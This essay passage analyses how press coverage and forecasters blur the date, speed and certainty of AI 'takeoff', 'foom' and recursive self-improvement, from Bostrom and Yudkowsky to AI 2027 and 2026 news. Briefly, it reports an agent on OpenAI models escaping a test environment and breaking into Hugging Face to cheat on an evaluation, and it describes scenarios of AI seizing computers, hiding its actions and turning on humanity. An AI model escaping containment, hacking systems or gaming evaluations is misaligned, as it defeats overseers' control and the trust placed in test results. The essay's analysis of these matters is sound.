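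But recursive self-improvement is a process, and an intelligence explosion is one possible result of it. If *r* is 1, for example, AI keeps improving itself without ever speeding up, which would still count as an explosion under TIME's entry. The mistake mattered more three years later, when AI companies began reporting early signs of recursive self-improvement in their own work.

TIME had no entry for "takeoff" or "foom". The technology site CNET defined both in an undated glossary that circulated as BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT Glossary 41 AI Terms that Everyone Should Know*. It lists "fast takeoff" and "hard takeoff" as other names for "foom", which it defines as the concept that if someone builds an AGI, "it might already be too late to save humanity".

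This definition gives only a feared consequence. It doesn't mention self-improvement, how long a takeoff would last, or whether one system or many would take off. The missing reasoning is probably that if superintelligence follows AGI within weeks, people won't have time to fix a dangerous AGI, so they have to finish the safety work before building it. On that reasoning, "too late" means too late once AGI exists. Cleo's dates leave until 2050 for that work, but someone who knows only the glossary entry could easily take "already" to mean now.

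CNET's entry also defines a fast takeoff as a prediction of disaster, although the term originally described only speed. By that definition, someone who expects superintelligence three weeks after AGI but thinks it will go well doesn't believe in a fast takeoff.

### Executives adopt the words

On 10 June 2025, two months after the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027*, Sam Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The event horizon was Kurzweil's image for the singularity, and "takeoff" came from the Extropians list.

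In his 2023 footnote, Altman had counted the takeoff from the first AGI, so a takeoff in that sense could have started by June 2025 only if AGI already existed. Altman pointed to more modest developments. Scientists were reporting that AI made them two or three times as productive, and researchers could use AI to speed up AI research. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and added that it wasn't the same as an AI updating its own code completely autonomously.

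Altman still considered large accelerations. He asked what would follow if people could do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", which would be 10 or 120 times as fast. By the arithmetic in Davidson's report, AI that took over 90% of research tasks and kept up with them would be enough for a tenfold acceleration. For a 120-fold acceleration, it would have to take over slightly more than 99%. Altman presented these speeds as hypothetical and gave no date for them.

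In the essay, "gentle" seems to describe how the change would feel to people living through it, since "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". Readers interpreted the word differently. In the *Fortune* newsletter *Past the event horizon?*, Jeremy Kahn (2025) inferred from the title that Altman belonged to the slow, "or at least, slowish", takeoff camp. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi read the essay as an attempt to reassure people that everything would be fine, and thought the default outcome was the opposite. A month-long takeoff could be harmless and a twenty-year takeoff could end badly, so readers can infer very little about *D* from the word "gentle".

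Kahn also explained "takeoff" to *Fortune*'s readers as a term of art for "the moment AI begins to self-improve". Kahn's next sentence mentions the debate over slow and fast takeoffs, but a moment has no length, so it can't be fast or slow. The definition covers only the start of the takeoff, and without an end there is no *D* to measure. Under this definition, it is natural to ask whether the takeoff has started instead of how long it will last.

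Kahn thought new research supported Altman, and described an experiment by computer scientist Jeff Clune and a team from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Their program, the Darwin Goedel Machine, takes a coding test, reads its performance logs, makes one change to its own code and takes the test again. It keeps every working version, including the worse ones, so that later attempts can start from any of them. After 80 generations, its score had risen from 20% to 50% on one coding benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another. The program rewrote the software around a language model, and the improvements still worked when the team swapped in a different model. This could count as a takeoff by Kahn's definition, but not by Bostrom's end points, because the program only got better at coding.

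IBTimes UK's *'The Takeoff Has Started'* soon defined takeoff in nearly the same words, as "the point when AI begins to self-improve". Its full headline also had Altman saying that AI "Is Already Rewriting Its Own Code", without the qualification in his essay.

In July 2026 Altman went further and told the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk wrote much the same on X, in reply to a post about recent advances in AI. The week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) covered the remarks for *Fortune* in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* and defined the singularity as the "threshold" at which AI surpasses humans.

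Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told *Fortune* that the singularity had not arrived. He said it would require an AI that escapes control, sets its own goals and can sustain itself, and OpenAI had been able to shut these models down. His definition concerns independence, so AI could progress very quickly or very slowly without meeting it. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasted Altman's gradual version with Kurzweil's, which he described as "an unmistakable break". But Kurzweil's own book describes smooth growth, so by 2026 *Fortune* was giving his singularity the suddenness of Vinge's hard takeoff.

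### "Recursive self-improvement" becomes the press term

Companies also supplied the main term of 2026, "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article in the education company DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, The Batch, the phrase "erupted on social media" after Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, reported on its engineers' productivity. As of May 2026, Claude wrote or co-wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool, Claude Code. Engineers were each contributing eight times as many lines of code as in early 2023. Claude Code's success rate on problems where even the criteria for success were unclear had risen from under 20% in September 2025 to 76%.

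Anthropic thought these trends pointed toward AI systems that "design and refine themselves", and outlined three futures. In the first, AI remains less capable than the best engineers. In the second, AI keeps speeding up software engineering, but people still control the research that produces new models. In the third, AI becomes able to improve itself. Anthropic considered the second future the most likely, although its report made the phrase "recursive self-improvement" famous.

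Other companies quickly took up the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). OpenAI said it saw "early signs" of such improvement in current systems, and Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI published two pieces that discussed RSI, one of which used the abbreviation without spelling it out. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the day "RSI day at OpenAI" and wrote of the term, "I think it's their new AGI".

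Like AGI, RSI can refer to systems of very different ability, so two people can agree about what AI can do but disagree about whether RSI has arrived. Some critics, including several quoted in The Batch, also see the term as partly marketing.

"Foom" came back at about the same time, in German. Martin Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, told readers of *Der Spiegel* that AI researchers had used the word since 2008 for a dramatic increase in performance. The year is right, but the earliest known use is by Hanson, an economist rather than an AI researcher. The German headline includes both "bald" (soon) and "Foom", and the article is mostly about how soon. Clune gave about a 10% chance of a self-improving AI within two years and 50% within five, which are estimates of when self-improvement will start. The only estimate of how long an AI would then need to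 pass human intelligence is "within a short time", in the introduction above the article.

The abbreviation RSI reached Chinese readers untranslated. The technology outlet APPSO wrote *号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* (2026), which Huxiu republished on 15 September, and asked in the headline what the "RSI" flooding the internet was. APPSO presented it as the industry's next buzzword after AGI, only days after OpenAI's president had described the model GPT-6 Astra as touching the threshold of AGI. The article defines RSI as AI that writes its own code, runs its own experiments, changes its own training and passes the changes on to a stronger successor. Development might then accelerate until people could no longer understand or control it.

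APPSO also gave readers a scale, taken from a preprint by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other institutions. At level 1, AI carries out improvements that people have planned. At level 2 it looks for its own ways to improve, and at level 3 it decides what experience it needs. At level 4 it turns feedback from real use into lasting changes, and at level 5 it can change the method of improvement itself. Under this scheme, an AI that checks its own answers is only correcting itself. The scale measures how much of the work people have handed over, not how quickly an AI would move from one level to the next.

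### From a process to a threshold

On 19 September 2026, *Fortune* carried *What is recursive self-improvement?*, an explainer by the Associated Press reporters Kaitlyn Huamani and Barbara Ortutay. The explainer reported that leading AI companies define the term differently. Some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others require AI to do the work fully autonomously.

The reporters then quoted two experts who, in effect, defined recursive self-improvement differently. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said a kind of it had been going on for years, because people use each generation of models to help write the code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, meant AI that designs its successor, which designs the next one, and so on. He thought the important thing was that the process gets faster as AI does more of it.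 Aguirre called building such a system probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity", and *Fortune* put that in the headline.

Three days later Axios published an explainer, *What "RSI" means*. Herb Scribner (2026) chose the stricter meaning and defined RSI as the ability of an AI model to build better versions of itself "without human guidance". The article's evidence shows degrees of automation. OpenAI has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments. Claude leads about 26% of Anthropic's research and development work and collaborates on 90% of it. Yet Scribner describes the companies as close to "the RSI rubicon" and refers to "the RSI threshold" and a "milestone". The article asks "How close are we to RSI?" and answers that "RSI isn't here yet".

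Crossing the Rubicon means taking a step that nobody can take back. The phrase refers to the river that Julius Caesar crossed with his army in 49 BC, starting a civil war. Scribner's figures don't show whether a company could reverse the automation of its research. The article includes a useful caution that crossing the threshold would not be dangerous in itself, but it gives no estimate of how long it would take to get from RSI to superintelligence. Readers learn that an event is approaching and that some people fear a doomsday afterward, so they could easily assume that the doomsday would follow almost immediately.

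Scribner also quotes Good, but only his sentence about the last invention people need ever make. Scribner leaves out the sentences before it, which explain why a machine that can design machines would lead to an explosion. Good's remark therefore reads as a warning about control, without the mechanism that the article is about.

Scribner's "isn't here yet" is correct under the Axios definition, and Thickstun's "for years" is correct under the looser one. In 2026, the answer depended mostly on the definition:

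| Who | What counts as recursive self-improvement | Has it arrived? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thickstun, in Fortune | People use older models to help build newer ones | Yes, for years |
| Aguirre, in Fortune | AI designs its successor, and so on, autonomously | Not yet, but close |
| APPSO, in Huxiu | Five levels of autonomy | Mostly at levels 2 and 3 |
| Scribner | AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance | "Isn't here yet" |
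| *RSI Is the New AGI* | AI runs the whole loop, which continues indefinitely | No, and it is "distant" |

Full autonomy is arguably a threshold. By Davidson's arithmetic, research goes at least ten times as fast when AI does 90% of the tasks, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. At 100% the formula gives no finite answer, because no human work remains to slow research down, and the pace depends on other limits such as computing power. Automating the last few tasks could therefore speed up research much more than automating the first few.

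By the same arithmetic, the tenfold acceleration comes while people are still doing a tenth of the work, so someone waiting for news that RSI had arrived could miss it. Anthropic's figure is much lower, at 26%. Even if Claude did that share with no supervision, which it doesn't, research would be guaranteed to go only about 1.35 times as fast.

Anthropic also used this kind of language, which Axios did not invent. *Der Spiegel* quoted the company as writing that RSI systems "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". In a November 2026 Anthropic video for prospective investors, which Willison transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown talked about "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company train an equally intelligent model with less computing. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of computing do the work of 100, and because multipliers stack, a second such discovery would let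 the same 25 units do the work of 400. Brown described this process as already under way and said it could accelerate "as we approach recursive self-improvement", when Claude would find the multipliers entirely by itself.

Five days after the Axios explainer, the economics blogger Noah Smith used most of the old vocabulary in his introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay by Ramez Naam (2026). Smith wrote that the AI world widely expects self-improving AI to bring about a "fast takeoff" or "FOOM", and with it a technological Singularity. He called this an "event" and a "moment", and said that many people in the industry believe it is "close at hand".

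The introduction thus presents a process, its speed and its supposed result as a single event with an approaching date. Smith also referred to "the 'FOOM' of Vernor Vinge novels", although the word came from the 2008 debate. Vinge's own term was "hard takeoff", and he didn't require it to start in a single system.

Smith was agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion would happen and doubted that it mattered much. He expected the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" whether or not it "explodes into an actual god in 2027". Both cases could start from the same AI in 2026 and end with something similar, but the slower one would give people about thirteen more years to adapt. Smith didn't say how long an explosion would take, but a few lines later Naam, who was skeptical of one, described a fast takeoff as a surge to superintelligence in "a year, months, or even days".

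In October 2026 Jane Street, where Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued in person fifteen years before, returned to their debate with a new panel.

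## The view that coverage misreports what forecasters say

Many of the articles and glossaries that popularized these terms left out how long a takeoff would last, or gave a single date for the whole process. One explanation is that forecasters distinguish the date, the duration and the degree of certainty, but reporters lose these distinctions when they shorten a forecast to a sentence or headline. Few readers look up the original, so most would not notice what was missing. Anyone can check this explanation where the forecast and the story about it are both public, and three cases from 2026 support it fairly well.

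### A couple of years or a couple of months

On 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the world is "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away" from AI as good as the best humans at AI research. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel expected automated research to produce so much progress in a single year that AI would match the best experts in every field "soon thereafter", by 2030 but plausibly as early as 2027.

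Four days later, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) wrote on the website Tech Policy Press that Patel had predicted the world is "a couple of months away ... from" such AI. The ellipsis suggests a cut after "away", but Patel's sentence has only a comma there. Salvaggio instead left out the words before the quotation starts, "only a couple of years away, and possibly only". This omission presents the early end of Patel's range as the whole forecast and removes the "possibly".

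The misquotation also makes the takeoff look longer. Patel's main estimates are about late 2028 for the automated researchers and by 2030 for the AI that matches every expert, a gap of one or two years at most. Salvaggio kept "by 2030, or earlier" for the second milestone but moved the first to about January 2027, so the gap could be three years or more. Salvaggio also left out "soon thereafter" and the year of compressed progress. Someone who read only Tech Policy Press would think Patel expects automated research sooner than Patel does, and slower progress after it.

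Salvaggio, who doubts that success on tasks that can be checked automatically will carry over to the rest of AI research, kept at least one qualification. One paragraph before the shortened quotation, the article gives METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress and includes METR's phrase "with substantial uncertainty". Tech Policy Press edited the page about two and a half hours after publishing it, but the shortened quotation was still there the next day.

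### "Could" and "will"

On 28 September 2026 Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than a dozen others, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, published a paper on the consequences of automating AI research. According to GovAI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, automation "could lead to" an intelligence explosion that compresses years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, which would then help build better AI systems. The paper describes the evidence that this loop would overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks as "preliminary".

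Bradley Olson (2026) covered the paper for Axios on the same day, in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. In the first sentence, Olson reported the authors' warning that automation "could" rapidly speed up progress. A few lines later, under "Driving the news", Olson wrote that according to them, AI that can automate its own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion. Further down, under "Reality check", Olson reported that they consider an explosion far from certain, and listed computing constraints, the difficulty of automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs as possible obstacles.

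Replacing "could" with "will" can change the probability of a forecast. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI research is fully automated by 2030, and a 50% chance that full automation then leads to an intelligence explosion. The chance of an explosion by that route is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. If automation *will* cause an explosion, the chance is 60%. A forecast of when research will be automated can then become a forecast of superintelligence too.

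Olson reported the speed accurately, writing that a year's worth of advances could take a matter of weeks. But the article also defined recursive self-improvement as AI systems improving themselves "rapidly". Six days earlier, the Axios explainer had defined it by the lack of human guidance and didn't mention speed.

In *The window for action may close*, which The Next Web published less than six hours after Olson's piece, Alina Maria Stan (2026) wrote that automated research "could" set off an intelligence explosion and that the explosion "could" compress years into months. Stan also wrote that some extrapolations suggested AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, but called them "tentative". A short news story can therefore include a date, a speed and the doubts about both.

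In fairness to Olson, anyone who reads the whole Axios article will learn that the authors were unsure. The mistake is one verb, but it is in the sentence that states the news.

### The end of the world in April 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years. It became famous, and a month later the US vice president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to it in an interview. In Scott Alexander's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, reaches superintelligence by early 2028, and has automated most of the economy by about 2029. If its goals conflict with people's, it could move against them as early as 2030. It waits until then because it needs an economy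 that can keep it running without human workers. The scenario also has a more hopeful ending.

In January 2026 the business magazine Inc covered the scenario under the headline *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*. A blog's copy of the article opens by saying that Daniel Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". It then says he and his co-authors had announced that unchecked development would lead to superintelligence by that month and so destroy humanity.

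Inc's version is wrong about the date, the duration and the certainty. The scenario's disaster comes in 2030, and only in one of its endings. Inc has superintelligence and the end of humanity arriving by the same month, although Alexander had put about two years between them. Inc may have taken the month from the scenario's publication date, April 2025.

Smaller errors can also change a date as one outlet follows another. The Guardian's *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026) correctly reported that in one possible ending AI kills everyone "by mid-2030" to make room for solar panels and data centers. An article on the Irish site TechCentral.ie, which makes the same points in much the same order, says AI wipes out humanity "by the mid-2030s", which is up to five years later.

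### Later in January, earlier in April

Inc and the Guardian were both reporting on the AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo's group released at the end of December 2025. On 6 January the Guardian wrote that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reprinted the opening of the Guardian story. A day later eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) added a second headline about a "Leading AI Doomsayer" rethinking the timeline for "Humanity's End".

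The new forecast moved the dates for AI that can code autonomously and for superintelligence. It had no date for humanity's end, as the Guardian itself reported further down in its article.

Later that month the AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which complained of errors in stories by the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. Its first complaint was that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the forecasters were confident about 2027. This criticism is fair to Inc but harsh on the Guardian, which had written that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines.

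The second complaint is that coverage can confuse two ways of summarizing a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives in 2026, 20% for 2027, 15% for 2028 and 10% for 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the total chance reaches 50%, falls in 2029, because the earlier years total only 45%. A newspaper that printed the mode one year and the median the next would report a two-year delay even if the forecast hadn't changed.

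The Guardian wrote that autonomous coding was now likely "in the early 2030s, as opposed to 2027", but 2027 was the mode in the AI 2027 scenario, meaning the single most likely year. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 when the scenario came out to December 2030 as of January 2026.

The group's third complaint was that reporters had attributed Eli Lifland's numbers to his colleague Kokotajlo. The model's website showed a forecast based on Lifland's assumptions by default, and a note in the corner explained this. Kokotajlo's own median for an Automated Coder was late 2029, so the "early 2030s" in a story about Kokotajlo changing his mind was Lifland's later forecast. The group has since changed the default.

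But the reporters had an excuse, because the AI Futures Project had itself compared the old model with the new one in its December announcement. With every assumption at its median value, one version of the old model put the automation of coding in January 2027 and another put it in September 2028. The new model put it in December 2031, a delay of between three and five years. "From 2027 to the early 2030s" is a fair summary of the larger figure, but it describes a change in a model, and Kokotajlo's own forecast had changed by less.

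None of the complaints is about takeoff, although the new model's median takeoff was longer than the old one's. The Guardian gave the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, which are probably a few years apart, but didn't point out that this step takes about a year in the scenario. The forecasters wrote that takeoff is at least as important to forecast as timelines, "despite getting far less attention", and that they were discussing timelines only because the articles had.

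Three months after the headlines about a delay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the time between the two milestones hardly changed. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly further in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

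The November update changed the dates much more. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought one would probably arrive in 2027, which moved Kokotajlo's median at least a year earlier.

| Update | Arrival date | Length of takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Three to five years later, in the model | Longer |
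| April 2026 | About a year and a half earlier | Almost unchanged |
| November 2026 | At least a year earlier, for Kokotajlo | No new figure in the summary |

Some of the coverage in November was careful. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site (roughly, "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune"), kept the condition that companies don't deliberately slow down. It also warned readers that METR had introduced one of its key figures, AI's share of the recent acceleration, with "We guess". But according to the page's one-line description, the forecast for a superhuman researcher moved forward by five months. The article correctly explains that five months is how far the acceleration is ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, if METR is right. The forecast itself had moved by more than twice as much.

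### How forecasters blur the distinctions

The forecasters' own writing sometimes encourages reporters' mistakes, starting with the titles. "AI 2027" names a single year, though most of its authors expected things to happen later. Alexander explained in April 2025 that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and that it would be "annoying to change". He subtitled his introduction "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's group didn't add a note to the scenario's opening about the mode (the most likely year) and their longer medians until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. They later admitted that they hadn't reported their old medians very prominently.

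Lifland's group had accused four newspapers of missing the distinction between the median and the mode, but in August 2026 he was still relaxed about it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he said the group had tried to describe what it thought was most likely, and added of the timelines that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

Alexander also mixed up date and speed in the same introduction. He asked whether the team really thought things would "move this fast" and answered "Sort of no", because Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028. The question seems to be about speed, but a later median only means that the explosion starts later. Alexander then called the scenario roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". He wrote separately that other team members also expected automation to progress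 more slowly, but a reporter could easily conclude that "fast" means "soon".

The November update is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. In bold near the top, the authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher is likely if nobody substantially slows down on purpose. The title omits that condition, replaces "likely" with "looks like" and "will", and refers to an intelligence explosion instead of a researcher. Press coverage is criticized for this kind of mismatch, but here it appears in the forecasters' own title.

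Even careful writers use different names for the same kind of system. Patel's subtitle is "Why I now expect superintelligence by 2030", and by "superintelligence" Patel means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Kokotajlo and Lifland mean almost exactly the same thing by "AGI" when they plot their forecasts. A reporter who put "superintelligence by 2030" from one source next to "AGI by 2030" from the other would seem to have found a disagreement about takeoff, even though both sources were forecasting the same milestone.

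Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, wrote that different people are talking about different things and that careful people will be precise. He listed six possible endpoints for a timeline, including a system with particular abilities, an effect on the physical world, the point of no return and everyone's death. Earlier in the post, he used "superintelligence" both for AI that can fully automate AI research and for AI that can do every digital task. Under definitions that broad, a superhuman AI researcher is already a superintelligence, so there is no time between the two to report.

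Forecasters themselves can be unclear about how certain they are. Anthropic has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027 without giving a probability that journalists could report. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to work out how likely the company thinks this is. Some of Anthropic's statements, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%, and others don't.

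### Why early and fast often go together

A better excuse for confusing the date of AGI with the speed of takeoff is that the same facts affect both. Suppose that, without AI's help, AGI would take six more years of research and superintelligence another six after that. If AI doubles the pace of research before AGI and makes it twelve times as fast afterward, AGI arrives in three years and the takeoff lasts six months. If AI doesn't speed up research before AGI and only doubles the pace afterward, AGI arrives in six years and the takeoff lasts three. Someone who becomes convinced that AI is very useful for AI research should therefore expect both an earlier AGI and a shorter takeoff.

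In December 2025, the group forecast full coding automation five years later than before. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI along the way. The old model had not properly allowed for ideas becoming harder to find, and it had overestimated how much the AI systems of the next few years would speed up research. The forecasters also became less confident that improvement would keep accelerating after AI took over the research, which lengthened their forecast takeoff.

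Evidence that all AI progress is slower or faster than forecast changes both the expected start and the expected length of a takeoff. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In that scenario, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence takes up 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become about 32, and the twelve-month takeoff becomes about 18 months, which would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026 they put the pace at about 75%, which would make the takeoff 16 months long.

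But the link doesn't always hold. In April the forecasters moved the dates by a year and a half but barely changed the gap between them, because the new evidence mostly showed that AI's coding abilities were improving faster than expected. In the example above, if AGI needs 20 more years of research instead of six, with the same strong help from AI, it arrives in ten years and the takeoff still lasts only six months, which is close to what Cleo expects.

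A reader can't infer much about any one forecast from a correlation like this. Suppose 50 of 100 forecasters expect AGI within ten years, and that 30 of those 50 expect a fast takeoff, compared with 20 of the other 50. Learning only that a forecaster expects a fast takeoff then raises the chance that they expect AGI within ten years from 50% to 60%. Even a real correlation several times stronger than this invented one would leave plenty of forecasters like Cleo. Reporters should still give both the date and the duration when a forecaster has published both.

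### How common the errors are

It is hard to say how often reporters make these mistakes, because the cases here are ones where someone noticed an error. The AI Futures Project named five outlets that had annoyed it but did not count those that got the forecast right. Estimating a rate would require collecting a representative sample of stories and comparing each with its source.

In 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who is also a co-author of the September 2026 paper, published the best-known study of how the press covers AI, an analysis of three decades of *New York Times* articles. They tracked how optimistic the articles were and which hopes and fears about AI they raised. They did not count how often articles confused arrival dates with takeoff speeds, and almost everything discussed here happened after their study.

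The known errors also go in both directions. Salvaggio made Patel's forecast sound sooner, and Inc dated the end of the world three years too early. The Guardian exaggerated how much later Kokotajlo now expected AI, and TechCentral.ie dated a fictional extinction too late. Misreporting can partly explain why people think a fast takeoff means AI is coming soon, since most of these errors involve dates and some make AI sound closer. It explains the "overnight" reading less well, because only Inc's story made the change look almost instantaneous, and Salvaggio's error made Patel's takeoff look slower.

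## The view that "overnight" is what "fast takeoff" first meant

The expectation that superintelligence will appear overnight may come more from the early texts than from reporters' errors. Vinge wrote in 2005 that a hard takeoff would take "perhaps less than 100 hours", and over the next decade the best-known writers on the subject also wrote of hours and days. On this view, a journalist who says that a fast takeoff would happen overnight is repeating the original claim accurately, and forecasters have since changed what they mean by the term.

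### "Weeks or hours"

On 1 December 2008, nearly three weeks into the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky later published as a book, Yudkowsky defined a "fast" increase in capability as one that took "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". By the end of it, the AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could soon deliver technology that would take people decades to develop. He added that most people who rejected this scenario objected to the speed, whereas Hanson objected to the idea that it would be local. Opponents in 2008 therefore also took the claim to be about very short times.

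Yudkowsky's next post, *Hard Takeoff*, mentions an even shorter time, "five minutes", but that is how long an AI takes to spread onto five thousand times as much hardware, not how long the takeoff lasts. He contrasted this with the brains of human ancestors, which grew fivefold over about five million years. He also imagined an AI that would need fifty years to make just the improvements it already had in mind, but then took over poorly defended computers on the internet. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast. The fifty years of work would then take five years, or less if each improvement sped up the next, as he expected.

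The post gives no figure for how long the whole process would take. Yudkowsky thought that sudden insights, bottlenecks and windfalls of computing power would make one impossible to calculate, and wrote, "So I stick to qualitative predictions." A commenter named Phil objected that someone who can't make quantitative predictions can't say that a foom might take an hour or a day, "but not six months". Yudkowsky answered that he was only predicting that AI would miss "the human timescale keyhole", meaning that it would either improve so slowly that it hardly seemed to improve, or too fast for people to keep up.

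Yudkowsky gave numbers for this on 11 December. A processor running at 2 GHz takes two billion steps a second, or about 10¹⁵ in a week and nearly 10¹⁹ in a century. He called the range between the two "a narrow window". If someone thinks a takeoff could need anywhere from 10¹⁰ steps (five seconds) to 10²⁵ (about 160 million years), and considers every power of ten in that range equally likely, the chance that it takes less than a week is about one in three, and the chance that it takes between a week and a century is about one in four.

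This is a reason to take very short takeoffs seriously, but a one-in-four chance is larger than the word "keyhole" suggests. The calculation also assumes that only computing steps matter. Phil had already pointed out that an AI would depend on people for a time, for example to build its parts.

In the same post, within ten days of writing "weeks or hours", Yudkowsky said that "the core argument does not require one-week speed" and would still hold if FOOM took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

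Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have abandoned the short durations, though. In a 2013 paper, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he imagined minds running a million times as fast as a human one. They could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and more than two thousand years of it, the time from Socrates' birth to Turing's death, in less than 21 hours. Those speeds were hypothetical, meant to show that computer hardware might stop improving at its usual pace once such minds were designing it. In a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky still allowed that an AI able to hide its actions almost completely might come "only 2 hours" before one that could hide them completely.

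### Minutes, hours or days

The best evidence for the view is in chapter 4 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online list of what various authors mean by the term, gives the starting point as a system at roughly the human level. The end point is intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". In a fast takeoff, AI would therefore have to go from matching one person to far surpassing all of humanity combined in a few days at most.

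A blog's notes on the chapter, also titled *Superintelligence* (2020), quote Bostrom's warning about this case: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." A reader of that passage who told a friend that superintelligence could arrive overnight would have understood it correctly. Khatchadourian's "in short order", in the 2015 *New Yorker* profile, was milder than the book.

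Other people used the words in much the same way. AI Impacts repeats Bostrom's three categories and considers them "seemingly in line with common usage". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay from the effective altruism community, calls it "simply absurd" that AI could go from clearly below human level to obviously above it in days or hours, since scientific projects don't work that quickly. This step is larger than the one Bostrom defined because it starts clearly below human level, but even this well-informed critic thought the proposal was about days or hours.

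Bostrom's categories also leave a gap between fast takeoffs, which last up to days, and moderate ones, which last at least months, so there is no name for Ada's three weeks or for the "weeks" in Yudkowsky's definition. Yudkowsky said a two-year FOOM would still support his argument, but on Bostrom's scale that is a moderate takeoff. LessWrong's wiki described a hard takeoff as one that happens "in a matter of minutes, days, or months", which includes takeoffs of several months that Bostrom would have called moderate.

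A definition of a fast takeoff also isn't a prediction that one will happen. Bostrom thought that people should take both fast and moderate takeoffs seriously, and wrote that a slow one "cannot be excluded". His basic formula, as summarized in *Superintelligence 6*, the notes for an online reading group, is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort each gain in intelligence takes. If the effort doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises twice as fast. But without numbers for both quantities, the formula is as consistent with a takeoff of thirty years as with one of three days. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* found the chapter's case for faster over slower takeoffs "weak", and wished it had given some idea of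 how much the optimization power would grow. Bostrom clearly defined a fast takeoff as one that takes "minutes, hours or days", but his arguments didn't establish that AI would improve that quickly.

### The hacker's basement

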